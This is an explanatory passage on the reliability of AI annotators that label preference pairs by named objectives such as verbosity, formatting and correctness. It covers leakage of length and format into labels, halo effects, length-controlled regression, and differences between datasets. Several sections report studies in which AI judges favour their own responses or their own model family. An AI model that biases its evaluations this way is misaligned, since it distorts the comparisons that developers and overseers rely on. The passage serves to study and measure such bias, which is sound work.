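Many of the associations make sense. Concision was negatively associated with both verbosity and structured formatting, and an avoidant tone was positively associated with refusing to answer. The associations of factual correctness with formatting, verbosity, examples and confidence, mentioned above, are harder to interpret.

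The links could be real, because a model with more knowledge of a subject can give more detail and better examples, and a confident tone is more justified. If the annotator labels such responses correctly, its labels for these objectives will agree.

The other explanation is leakage, in which a property that isn't part of the objective affects the label. An annotator that can't check a claim may rely on visible features such as headings and length. Single-vote Gemini matched people's choices on factual correctness only 64% of the time, so leakage could have affected many of its labels.

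Individual models show a similar pattern, as those with higher verbosity scores also tended to score higher on factual correctness. Findeis and colleagues compared ten models with GPT-4o. Across those ten, the correlation between the published verbosity and correctness scores is about 0.88 when Gemini labels the data and about 0.61 when Claude Haiku 4.5 does. GPT-5.1-Chat, which had the lowest verbosity score by far, scored −0.05 on correctness with Gemini's labels and −0.03 with Claude's. Its short answers may leave out correct details, or the annotators may underrate short answers.

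However, length doesn't fully explain the correctness scores. With Gemini's labels, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on correctness (0.18 and 0.19), but Claude scored much lower on verbosity (0.09 versus 0.38). Ten models from three companies are also too few to separate the two explanations.

### Editing only the length or format

A direct test would change the length or format of a response, keep its claims the same and ask for the labels again:

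1. Label a set of pairs for factual correctness.
2. Choose one response in each pair at random and change only its format, for example by adding headings and bullet points.
3. Label the pairs again, with the responses in the same order as before.
4. Count the labels that move towards the edited response and subtract those that move away from it.

If the annotator judges only the facts, any label changes will be ordinary inconsistency and should go about equally in both directions. Suppose that in 200 pairs, 30 labels move towards the response with added formatting and 10 move away. The net shift is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six, so the formatting has almost certainly affected the labels. A split of 22 to 18 could easily be due to chance.

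The effect of format on labels is easier to test than the effect of length. A program can remove bold and heading formatting without changing a word, but it is hard to make an answer longer without adding claims or padding. If the added text contains useful facts, a change in the label may be justified.

Translation offers a similar test because it changes how an answer looks while keeping its content. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven AI judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to general-knowledge questions, with one answer in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They instructed the judges not to consider the language. They used 11,478 questions in each language and showed every judge except GPT-5.1 the answers in both orders.

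They measured the preference for English by comparing accuracy in two situations:

$$\text{preference for English} = \text{Acc}_{\text{English correct}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{other correct}}$$

If a judge is right 85% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% when it is in the other language, its preference for English is 15 percentage points. A judge that ignored the language would have a preference of about zero.

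Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the results varied by model. Aya Expanse 32B almost always still favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured the one in the other language.

One possible cause is that judges favour text that is more predictable to them, as measured by perplexity. But M-Prometheus-14B's preferences correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Language still had an effect after the researchers controlled for perplexity, especially for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

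This is good evidence that something other than the facts can affect a choice about facts, even when the prompt rules it out. But it doesn't show how much bullet points or length would matter. A judge may also understand some languages poorly, whereas formatting rarely makes a response harder for a model to understand.

### When one label affects another

Leakage can also come from the other labels in the same reply. People who have a good general impression of someone tend to rate that person highly on separate qualities too, which psychologists call the halo effect. An annotator that has just labelled response A as clearer and better organised might similarly label it as more correct.

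*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looks for this effect in essay marking, where judges score several traits of each essay. The raw correlations between trait scores were high, averaging 0.48 to 0.79 depending on the judge. Those for trained human raters were similar, from 0.54 to 0.74. Much of this correlation is genuine, because students who organise an essay well often write good sentences too.

To isolate the halo effect, the researchers predicted the scores with a statistical model and correlated only what the model left unexplained. The average correlation across 12 AI judges fell to 0.26 (range 0.15 to 0.49). The correlation was close to zero for some human raters and about 0.26 for others. The AI judges therefore had a halo effect, but on average it was no larger than that of the worse group of human raters.

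Like the raw correlations, the kappas between objectives in Feedback Forensics combine real links with leakage. Even a good annotator would be expected to produce a high kappa between correctness and formatting.

The label for one criterion can also change depending on which other criteria are in the prompt, even when the response is the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this "rubric interference". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* warns that each added criterion creates more ways for criteria to interfere with each other. A prompt with 40 objectives has 780 pairs that could interfere.

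*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses a separate request for each criterion in its main experiments to avoid halo effects. This removes the influence of the other answers, but the annotator still sees each response's headings and length. Labelling some pairs with both separate and combined requests, as suggested earlier, would help here too. If the correctness and formatting labels agree less when the requests are separate, some of their agreement came from sharing a prompt. If the agreement doesn't change, the formatting itself may still affect the correctness labels.

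### Following a criterion that reverses the usual preference

An annotator that just picks the better response can seem to follow an objective, because the better response usually also shows more of that objective. A harder test uses two criteria that favour opposite responses.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), built such a test with GPT-4 Turbo. Each item has one prompt, two responses and two criteria. One item asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response is better when judged on nutritional and historical facts, and the second is better when judged on the economic effect on the food industry. A judge that ignores the criterion will get about half the answers right.

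| Judge | No criterion | With criterion | With a scenario instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49% | 85% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52% | 93% | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| People (100 items) | – | 97% | 95% |

These models scored each response separately, and the researchers compared the scores. In the last column, the judge was given a description of the user's situation instead of the criterion and had to infer what mattered. Accuracy was much lower there, which is a reason to state an objective explicitly. Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the items easy to judge once the criterion was known, so 90% is not a very high score.

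In another test, the prompt asked for bad examples and told the judge to rate poor responses higher. GPT-4 Turbo normally agreed with Chatbot Arena voters on 72% of pairs, so reversing every verdict would have lowered its agreement to about 28%. Its agreement fell to 39%, the rate expected if it had reversed roughly three-quarters of its verdicts. Llama 3 8B Instruct's agreement barely changed, going from 73% to 70%.

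These results are mainly of historical interest, since current models follow instructions much better than GPT-4 Turbo did. In Zhou and colleagues' more recent test, most judges still didn't fully follow the instruction to ignore language. Pitis and colleagues tested whether judges use a criterion, not whether they can leave something out, as Zhou and colleagues did. An annotator could be good at using a criterion and still let formatting affect its labels.

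The most useful pairs for testing objective labels would be those where the more accurate response is also shorter and plainer. An annotator that favors longer responses would do worse than chance on these pairs, but could do well on a random sample.

### What more recent judges favour

Wedgwood and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview choose the better response in 27,734 pairs. Each model agreed with people in about 70% of cases, but the models agreed with each other in about 82%. They seem to share some preferences that people don't have, so agreement between two AI annotators is weak evidence that their general preferences haven't affected their labels.

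The researchers used the same kind of sparse autoencoder as Movva and colleagues to identify what the judges favoured, and controlled for length. All three models preferred responses that focused on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. People were also at least seven percentage points more favourable than the models to responses about personal growth and resilience rather than emotions and empathy.

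The largest differences came from advice on Reddit. On questions about academic life and the law, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On the academic questions, it favoured longer and more formal answers, while users tended to prefer shorter and more casual ones. This suggests that a recent model can still strongly favour long, formal answers in some settings.

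The researchers could reliably describe 18 of the autoencoder's 32 features. All 32 together predicted GPT-5.1's choices with an AUC of only 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. Features from a neural network trained directly on those choices reached 0.81. An annotator could therefore have other, unidentified preferences that affect its labels. But GPT-5.1's choices were overall judgments, and a model that prefers formal answers may still be able to label accurately which response is more polite.

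### Controlling for length

The usual statistical remedy for length bias comes from AlpacaEval, a leaderboard on which an AI judge compares each model's responses with those of a baseline model. Developers could raise their model's win rate just by making its responses longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes as a logistic regression on the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form, it is

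$$\Pr(\text{model preferred}) = \sigma(\theta + \phi\,\ell_\Delta + \psi_x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's advantage over the baseline, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in length and $\psi_x$ is the effect of the instruction. After fitting the regression, the program sets $\ell_\Delta$ to zero and averages the predicted probabilities to estimate how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

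*RainbowPO* reports that removing the effect of length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that AlpacaEval's judge favoured length more than people did, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to length.

A developer could apply the same idea to objective labels by adapting the formula that Wedgwood and colleagues use for their features:

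$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

In this version, $D$ is 1 if the annotator labels response A as showing the objective more and 0 if it labels response B. The length-controlled effect is the average difference between the predicted probabilities for $D = 1$ and $D = 0$. If length has no effect and the labels are balanced between A and B, it equals kappa with chance agreement fixed at 0.5, so the two figures are easy to compare.

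Suppose the annotator labels 1,000 pairs for "provides more examples". In 800 of them, the response with more examples is also longer, and people choose it 60% of the time. In the other 200, that response is shorter, and people choose it 45% of the time. Overall, people choose the response with more examples in 570 pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.14. If length enters the regression only as which response is longer, the length-controlled effect is about 0.05.

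The drop may have occurred because people like long responses. In that case, the higher estimate included some of the effect of length, and 0.05 is the better estimate of the effect of examples. Or people may like examples, which make responses longer. In that case, controlling for length removes part of the effect that the developer wanted to measure. The 1,000 pairs fit both explanations, so the regression can't be used to determine which is right.

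Correcting for length is clearly wrong when a good response has to be longer. If a user asks for ten recipes and one response gives ten while the other stops after six, the extra length is part of following the request. Setting the length difference to zero estimates how people would judge ten recipes written in the space of six. For the objective "is more verbose", the correction would remove most of what the objective is meant to measure.

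Controlling for length also works badly when the labels follow length exactly. In the earlier politeness example, the annotator always labelled the longer response as more polite, so the regression has very little information for separating politeness from length, and its estimate for politeness may be unstable. Even when controlling for length works, it won't remove leakage from formatting or tone.

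A simpler check is to recalculate kappa using only pairs whose responses have similar word counts, for example within 10% of each other. If the kappa for politeness holds steady in these pairs, length is unlikely to explain the score. If it falls to zero, the labels may have reflected length rather than politeness, or being polite may have taken more words in the other pairs. Reading some of those other pairs would help to distinguish the two explanations.

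## Do AI annotators favour their own model family?

Many AI annotators favour their own model family when they judge which response is better, but usually by only a few percentage points once researchers allow for response quality. The best evidence for named objectives comes from Findeis and colleagues, who had a Gemini model and a Claude model label the same responses. Averaged over 40 objectives, neither family scored much higher when one of its own models was the annotator. The two annotators' scores sometimes differed a lot on single objectives, but the largest difference looks more like a difference in how they interpreted the objective than favouritism.

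### Recognition or familiarity

Zheng and colleagues published the first figures in 2023. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But the AI judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the bias was real.

One proposed cause of this bias is that a model recognises its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed models two summaries of a news article, one of them the model's own, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognised their own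 text, and the versions that recognised it better also preferred it more.

They also put the names of the models that wrote the summaries in the prompt, but swapped them. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labelled with its own name, even though the other model had written it. The *Feedback Forensics* prompt doesn't name the models, but a response that mentions its own developer could have the same effect, so it makes sense to remove such mentions before labelling.

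The other proposed cause is familiarity. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used Chatbot Arena votes to compare how often a judge agrees with people who preferred its own response and with people who preferred the other one. For GPT-4 these rates were 94.5% and 42.5%, a difference of 52 percentage points. Part of this gap may be unrelated to authorship, because it would also widen if GPT-4 writes in a style that AI judges like more than people do.

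They then measured perplexity, which was possible only for open models. Most of the judges rated text they found predictable more highly than people did, and at a given perplexity it made little difference whether the judge had written the text itself. If predictability explains the bias, it should extend to other models from the same developer, since they tend to write in similar ways.

Self-preference probably has causes besides familiarity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures it among the texts that judges found most predictable. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, judges still scored 1.48 on coding tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. Self-preference was also stronger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own.

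### Allowing for quality

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by subtracting independent "gold" judgements of quality from the judge's scores. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers and counts how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong.

Even this can exaggerate the bias. A model that got a question wrong will often struggle to judge other answers to it, and may pick its own by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the difference:

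$$\text{surplus} = \Pr(\text{picks own wrong answer}) - \Pr(\text{picks another model's wrong answer})$$

Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it picked another model's wrong answers. For Qwen 2.5 72B the gap was 19 points, so the bias doesn't always disappear. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own worse summaries less often than other models' worse ones, which makes the earlier evidence for self-recognition look weaker. However, the method could miss favouritism towards a model family if the other model belongs to the same family as the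 judge.

Family bias is easier to see in the work of Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, which is also closer to objective labels because the judges scored named qualities such as completeness, conciseness and logical correctness. Nine models wrote 5,364 responses. Trained people and the same nine models then scored them, and the researchers fitted a regression:

$$\tilde S = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}] + \eta_d$$

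Here $\tilde S$ is the judge's score and $S$ is the human score for the same response. The term $\delta_j$ accounts for the judge's general leniency, $\beta_j$ for how closely it follows the human scores, and $\eta_d$ for differences between the qualities. After these adjustments, $\gamma_j$ is the bonus for the judge's own responses, and $\lambda$ is the bonus for responses by other models in its family.

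GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The self-bias was only around 0.02, but this was enough to change rankings because most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was larger on logical correctness than on most other qualities. The regression used to estimate the bias assumes that judges and people otherwise score responses the same way. If Claude judges score a certain style higher than people do, and Claude models write in that style, the regression will count this as family bias.

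The most recent large study, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), collected 9,312 verdicts on overall quality from judges in four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). The same four judges assessed every family, and the study compared how much support a family's responses got from its own judge and from the other three. Yi's responses got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. All four families got more support from their own judge, with differences ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

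The more obvious calculation would compare the Yi judge's support for Yi with its support for the other families. This gives −0.4 points, because Yi's responses were generally the weakest and their low quality offsets the bonus. For Qwen, the strongest family, the same calculation gives 16 points instead of 7.6.

The effect shrank by 61% after controlling for how predictable each response was to the judge, but didn't shrink after controlling for human verdicts on quality. This fits the familiarity explanation, though Awuni and colleagues stress that it isn't proof. They tested only open models, all from 2024.

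Other checks have found less favouritism. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8% and a Llama judge by 2.6%, but a Qwen judge was 2.8% less favourable to its own family than the other judges were. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent family advantage with judges from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 generations.

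### The family test for named objectives

Findeis and colleagues tested this because they had used Gemini 2.5 Flash to describe how Gemini models differ from Claude and GPT models, and any favouritism could have distorted the comparison. They gave 500 prompts to ten models (four from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and three from Google) and paired each response with GPT-4o's response to the same prompt. After they removed failed and empty responses, 4,971 comparisons remained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then labelled these for the same 40 objectives as Gemini had. They didn't use an OpenAI annotator because GPT-4o was on one side of every comparison.

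Comparing the two annotators' scores directly would be a misleading test of favouritism. For "is more polite", Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.47 with Gemini's labels and −0.22 with Claude's. But the three newer GPT models also score higher with Gemini's labels, by 0.30 on average, and neither annotator belongs to that family. Much of the difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore comes from how the annotators judge politeness in general.

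The test removes this general difference with a method called difference in differences. For each model, the gap is its strength with Gemini's labels minus its strength with Claude's. The contrast for a family is then

$$\text{contrast} = \text{mean gap for the family} - \text{mean gap for the GPT models}$$

If each annotator gives higher scores to its own family, the contrast should be positive for Gemini models and negative for Claude models.

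The largest contrast was for "provides conclusions without full reasoning".

| Model | Gemini's labels | Claude's labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | −0.46 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.00 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5-Chat | −0.01 | −0.22 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 0.05 | 0.58 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.02 | 0.26 | −0.24 |

The mean gap is 0.35 for the Gemini models and −0.19 for the GPT models, so the Gemini contrast is

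$$0.35 - (-0.19) = 0.54$$

The mean gap for the four Claude models is close to zero, which gives a contrast of 0.19. Own-family bias would have made the contrast negative.

### Why the average hides so much

Averaged over all 40 objectives, the contrast was 0.025 for Gemini models and −0.016 for Claude models. Both have the sign expected from own-family bias, but they are tiny compared with the range of the scores, −0.85 to 0.84. The average absolute contrast was 0.11 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude. After correction for 80 tests, 17 of the 40 Gemini contrasts and 13 of the 40 Claude contrasts were statistically significant.

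| Objective | Gemini contrast | Claude contrast |
|---|---|---|
| provides conclusions without full reasoning | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| more actively engages with the user | −0.39 | −0.19 |
| provides more examples | −0.35 | −0.22 |
| uses more bold and italics text | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| is more polite | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| is more factually correct | −0.01 | −0.10 |
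| is more verbose | −0.04 | 0.03 |

The averages are small because positive and negative contrasts cancel. For Gemini models, the contrasts of 0.39 for confidence and −0.39 for engagement average to zero, even though changing the annotator would greatly change the result for either objective. The responses rarely differed on objectives such as refusals and offensive language, so the contrasts for these were almost exactly zero, which also lowers the average size.

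The results were broadly similar under both annotators. Findeis and colleagues ranked the ten models on each objective with both annotators and found a median rank correlation of 0.83. Resampling the data with a single annotator gave 0.93, so sampling noise explains some of the disagreement. Where both annotators found a significant difference from GPT-4o, they agreed on its direction in 95.5% of cases.

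That last figure leaves out the cases where only one annotator found a difference. With those included, the annotators reached the same conclusion in about 78% of cases for Claude and GPT models and 68% for Gemini models. When they disagreed, it was usually about whether there was a difference, and they rarely reached opposite conclusions.

Large differences between models are fairly safe to trust. Both annotators scored all three Gemini models between 0.65 and 0.71 for bold and italics, and scored GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat between −0.43 and −0.64. Close rankings are much less reliable. Gemini's labels rank Gemini 3.1 Pro as the most factually correct of the ten models (0.24), while Claude's rank Claude Opus 4.7 first (0.41), so each annotator favoured a model from its own family. With about 500 pairs per model, chance could account for the order at the top, but neither list is enough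 on its own to pick a winner.

### Favouritism or a different reading

The 0.54 contrast is a poor example of favouritism. Gemini scored every model close to zero on that objective, so nearly all of the contrast comes from Claude's labels, which closely follow length. Across the ten models, Claude's scores for "provides conclusions without full reasoning" have a correlation of about −0.97 with its scores for verbosity. The Claude annotator seems to treat a short answer as one that skips its reasoning. The Gemini models wrote longer answers than GPT-4o, and two of the three GPT models wrote much shorter ones, so treating short answers this way produces a large difference between the families without any preference for either.

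The objective also describes a fault, so an annotator that favoured its own model family would presumably give those models lower scores for it. But the test counts higher scores as own-family bias whether or not the objective is flattering, which is another reason to give little weight to the averages over all 40 objectives.

Annotators can differ widely for reasons other than model family. GPT-5.1-Chat, which belongs to neither annotator's family, scored 0.03 on "uses more casual language" with Gemini's labels and 0.63 with Claude's. Both annotators labelled it less formal than GPT-4o, at −0.39 and −0.67. Gemini seems not to have labelled a response casual just because it was less formal, much as it often didn't label the shorter of two long responses concise. Findeis and colleagues had used the casual-language objective in an earlier chart of how models changed over time, but replaced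 it because of the disagreement.

The same disagreement affects the family contrast. For casual language, the annotators differ by at most 0.16 on the Gemini models, but the Gemini contrast is 0.26 because the GPT models are the baseline and Claude's scores for two of them are much higher. The method assumes that, without favouritism, the annotators would differ by the same amount on every family. That assumption fails if the annotators interpret an objective differently and the families have different styles. Findeis and colleagues therefore treat self-preference as only one possible cause of the contrasts.

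A better test would control for style. For example, researchers could ask a Gemini and a Claude model to write answers with the same content, length and format, then check whether each annotator still favoured its own family's answers. Some differences in wording would remain, but the result would be harder to attribute to one family's tendency to write short answers.

### When it matters for preference pairs

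An annotator can favour its own family only when one response comes from that family and the other doesn't. Favouritism towards Google's models can't explain the scores for the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, because Meta made both. It can't bias the labels in Community Alignment either, because one model wrote all the responses. It is more likely to affect labels in Chatbot Arena, which often pairs models from different companies.

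Even there, the effect on a score for human preferences may be small. Suppose that pairs with exactly one response from the annotator's family make up a share $m$ of the dataset. In a share $f$ of those pairs, the annotator picks its relative regardless of the text, and people choose the relative's response in a share $w$ of them. These labels add

$$m f (2w - 1)$$

to the strength of the objective. If $m$ is 0.20, $f$ is 0.10 and $w$ is 0.60, they add only 0.004. If people are equally likely to choose either response, they add nothing on average, though they still weaken the score like other random errors.

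The effect is much larger when the toolkit describes a model from the annotator's own family. Every comparison with another family then includes one response from the annotator's family, which the toolkit always counts as the chosen one, so $m$ and $w$ are both 1. The same annotator would add 0.10 to the model's score. Favouritism therefore matters mainly when comparing models, or in datasets where people strongly preferred one family.

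A developer who knows which model wrote each response can check for favouritism without new labels by recalculating the score without the pairs that involve the annotator's family. If the score barely changes, it probably wasn't due to favouritism. A change is harder to interpret because the remaining pairs may also differ from the removed ones in topic or style.

### What a second annotator adds

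Findeis and colleagues recommend using an annotator from another model family to confirm any difference between families on a single objective. Changing the annotator typically shifted such differences by around 0.1, so a gap of 0.05 between Claude and Gemini models is weak evidence of a real difference if only one annotator measured it. A gap of 0.8 on bold text is very unlikely to disappear under a different annotator.

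The second annotator should ideally come from a model family that wrote neither response, though this isn't always possible when the data comes from dozens of models. Nor does it guarantee independence. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for evaluation, but warns that the bias may persist because different companies train on overlapping text. Two families can also share preferences that people don't have, as Wedgwood and colleagues' judges seemed to, so a second annotator may repeat the first one's mistakes about length or formatting.

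A second judge from a different model family seems more useful than one from the same family. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second judge checks the first judge's verdict on prompts that include a misleading cue, such as an appeal to authority. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the first judge, a second Qwen judge raised accuracy on the authority cue from 66.5% to 74%. GPT-4o worked better as the second judge on three of the four biases tested, though part of the benefit may come from its abilities rather than its different family.

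Larger panels also need some balance across model families. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge in a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

For objective labels, it is better to look at each annotator's scores before combining them. One annotator scores GPT-5.1-Chat's casual language at 0.03 and the other at 0.63, and the average of 0.33 matches neither annotator's reading of "casual". Reading some of the pairs where the labels differ would show what each annotator counts as casual. The developer can then rewrite the objective to specify the intended meaning and relabel the pairs.

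## Does a high score show what people wanted?

Even if every label is correct, a high score shows only that people's choices in one dataset tended to match an objective. People may have chosen for another reason that usually coincides with that objective, and the same objective can get the opposite score in another dataset. Researchers can rule out some of these other reasons by analysing many objectives together or by rewriting responses so that only one property changes.

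### What three datasets favour

Findeis and colleagues computed strengths for the human choices in three datasets. On the Chatbot Arena sample, the highest strengths were for structured formatting, verbosity and factual correctness.

| Objective | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| is more verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
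| provides more examples | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| uses more formal language | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| is more polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| includes more ethical considerations | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| is more concise | −0.09 | −0.29 | −0.23 |

Verbosity ranks first or second in all three datasets, but none of these preferences is overwhelming. The highest score, 0.34 for verbosity on MultiPref, means that people chose the more verbose response in about 68% of the pairs where the annotator picked one response as more verbose.

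The PRISM data also favours politeness and formality, which hardly mattered on Chatbot Arena. PRISM's conversations are about controversial topics, where a flippant answer is probably more annoying than in a request for code. But the subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because MultiPref also favours politeness and isn't limited to such topics.

Movva and colleagues got similar results with their autoencoder method. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. On PRISM, a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 points. The method controls for length, so a preference for long answers doesn't fully explain the preference for formatting.

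### Length or detail?

Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs and want useful detail, but don't care about length. In 900 pairs, the longer response is also the more detailed one. In the other 100, it is padded and the shorter response has more detail. People choose the more detailed response 60% of the time in both groups. The longer response then wins 540 times in the first group and 40 times in the second, so verbosity gets a strength of

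$$\frac{580 - 420}{1{,}000} = 0.16$$

This score is the same as the actual score on Chatbot Arena, though nobody in the example wanted a longer answer. Level of detail isn't on the standard list of 40 objectives, so the toolkit would report the preference for length but not the reason for it.

Findeis and colleagues call an objective "encouraged" if it correlates with the choices, but add that they "cannot establish causality or intent". Movva and colleagues say the same of their own results, but point out that a model can learn a feature from preference data whether or not that feature caused the choices. In the example, a reward model that simply favours length would predict 58% of the choices, almost as many as one that recognises detail. A high score is therefore a useful warning about what training might produce, even when it is a poor guide to what people wanted. A developer who assumed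 that people wanted length, and trained a model to write longer answers, could end up with padding.

Asking people for their reasons helps somewhat. Community Alignment, for example, includes written explanations, but Movva and colleagues note that such explanations are often brief and that people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately.

### One objective, opposite preferences

Some objectives have a high kappa in one dataset and a strongly negative one in another.

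| Objective | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more offensive | 0.74 | −0.70 | −0.43 |
| suggests illegal activities | 0.41 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| agrees with user even if factually incorrect | 0.29 | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| refuses to answer the question | −0.75 | 0.18 | −0.33 |
| is more factually correct | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Arena voters usually chose the more offensive response, while MultiPref's annotators rejected it almost as consistently, about 85% of the time. This conflict is barely visible in the strength scores (0.01 and −0.01) because offensiveness is relevant in only about 1% of pairs in both datasets.

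One likely reason is that Arena visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, some of which may ask for something crude. MultiPref's annotators judged answers to prompts from earlier datasets, so they hadn't asked for the offensive text themselves. The prompts also differ, since some of MultiPref's come from an Anthropic collection on helpfulness and harmlessness. But others come from Chatbot Arena, so this difference may not explain everything. Showing the 70 relevant Arena pairs to annotators like MultiPref's would help separate the effects of the people and the prompts.

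Movva and colleagues found similar conflicts between datasets. Refusals did badly on Chatbot Arena, but in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 percentage points less likely to win. Reddit users liked informal language and jokes, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. Developers often mix such datasets for training, and Movva and colleagues warn that the mixture may contain contradictory signals. Refusals could also score near zero in the mixture, even if people in each dataset had a clear preference. A score therefore depends on which people, prompts and responses are in the dataset.

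### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo

MultiPref's five verdicts per pair make it possible to compare different judges on the same responses. These are the five objectives on which the judges differed most, with two sets of verdicts each for experts and non-experts:

| Objective | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
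| uses more formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| uses more bold and italics text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| is more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

In absolute value, the scores are generally lowest for experts, higher for non-experts and highest for GPT-4-Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo may follow simpler heuristics than people, and non-experts simpler ones than experts. For example, an expert who checks whether the code runs will sometimes choose the shorter, plainer answer, which lowers the scores for length and formatting.

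Experts could also score lower because their choices are less consistent. Either explanation would lower all five scores by a similar proportion. The data roughly fit this pattern, since the experts' averages are 84% to 94% of the non-experts'. Comparing how often experts agree with each other and how often non-experts do would help distinguish the two explanations. If experts agree more often, they probably share criteria that the five objectives don't cover, but if they agree less often, inconsistency becomes more plausible.

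GPT-4-Turbo's scores may also be higher because it labels objectives such as formality much as Gemini does, and Gemini supplied the labels. This similarity can't explain the gap between experts and non-experts, who are all human. It should also have little effect on bold text, which a program can count, yet GPT-4-Turbo scores 0.21 there and the non-experts at most 0.17. Simpler heuristics therefore seem to explain the formatting gap better, while the similarity to Gemini could explain much of the gap on formal language. Recomputing the bold and length scores from simple counts would show how much the choice of annotator affects them.

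### Modelling many objectives together

The toolkit scores each objective separately, so length can get a high score because of detail. A joint regression estimates the effect of each objective while holding the others on the list constant. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted

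$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A shows feature $i$ more, −1 if response B does and 0 if they are similar. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters. The regression was Bayesian, which means that it updated a starting assumption about the weights only as far as the data justified. In this case, the assumption was that each weight was probably close to zero.

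In the example with 1,000 pairs, a regression that includes both detail and length can use the 100 pairs where the more detailed response is shorter. People chose the more detailed response in 60 of these, so the regression gives all the weight to detail. If detail isn't on the list, length gets the weight, as it did in the simple score.

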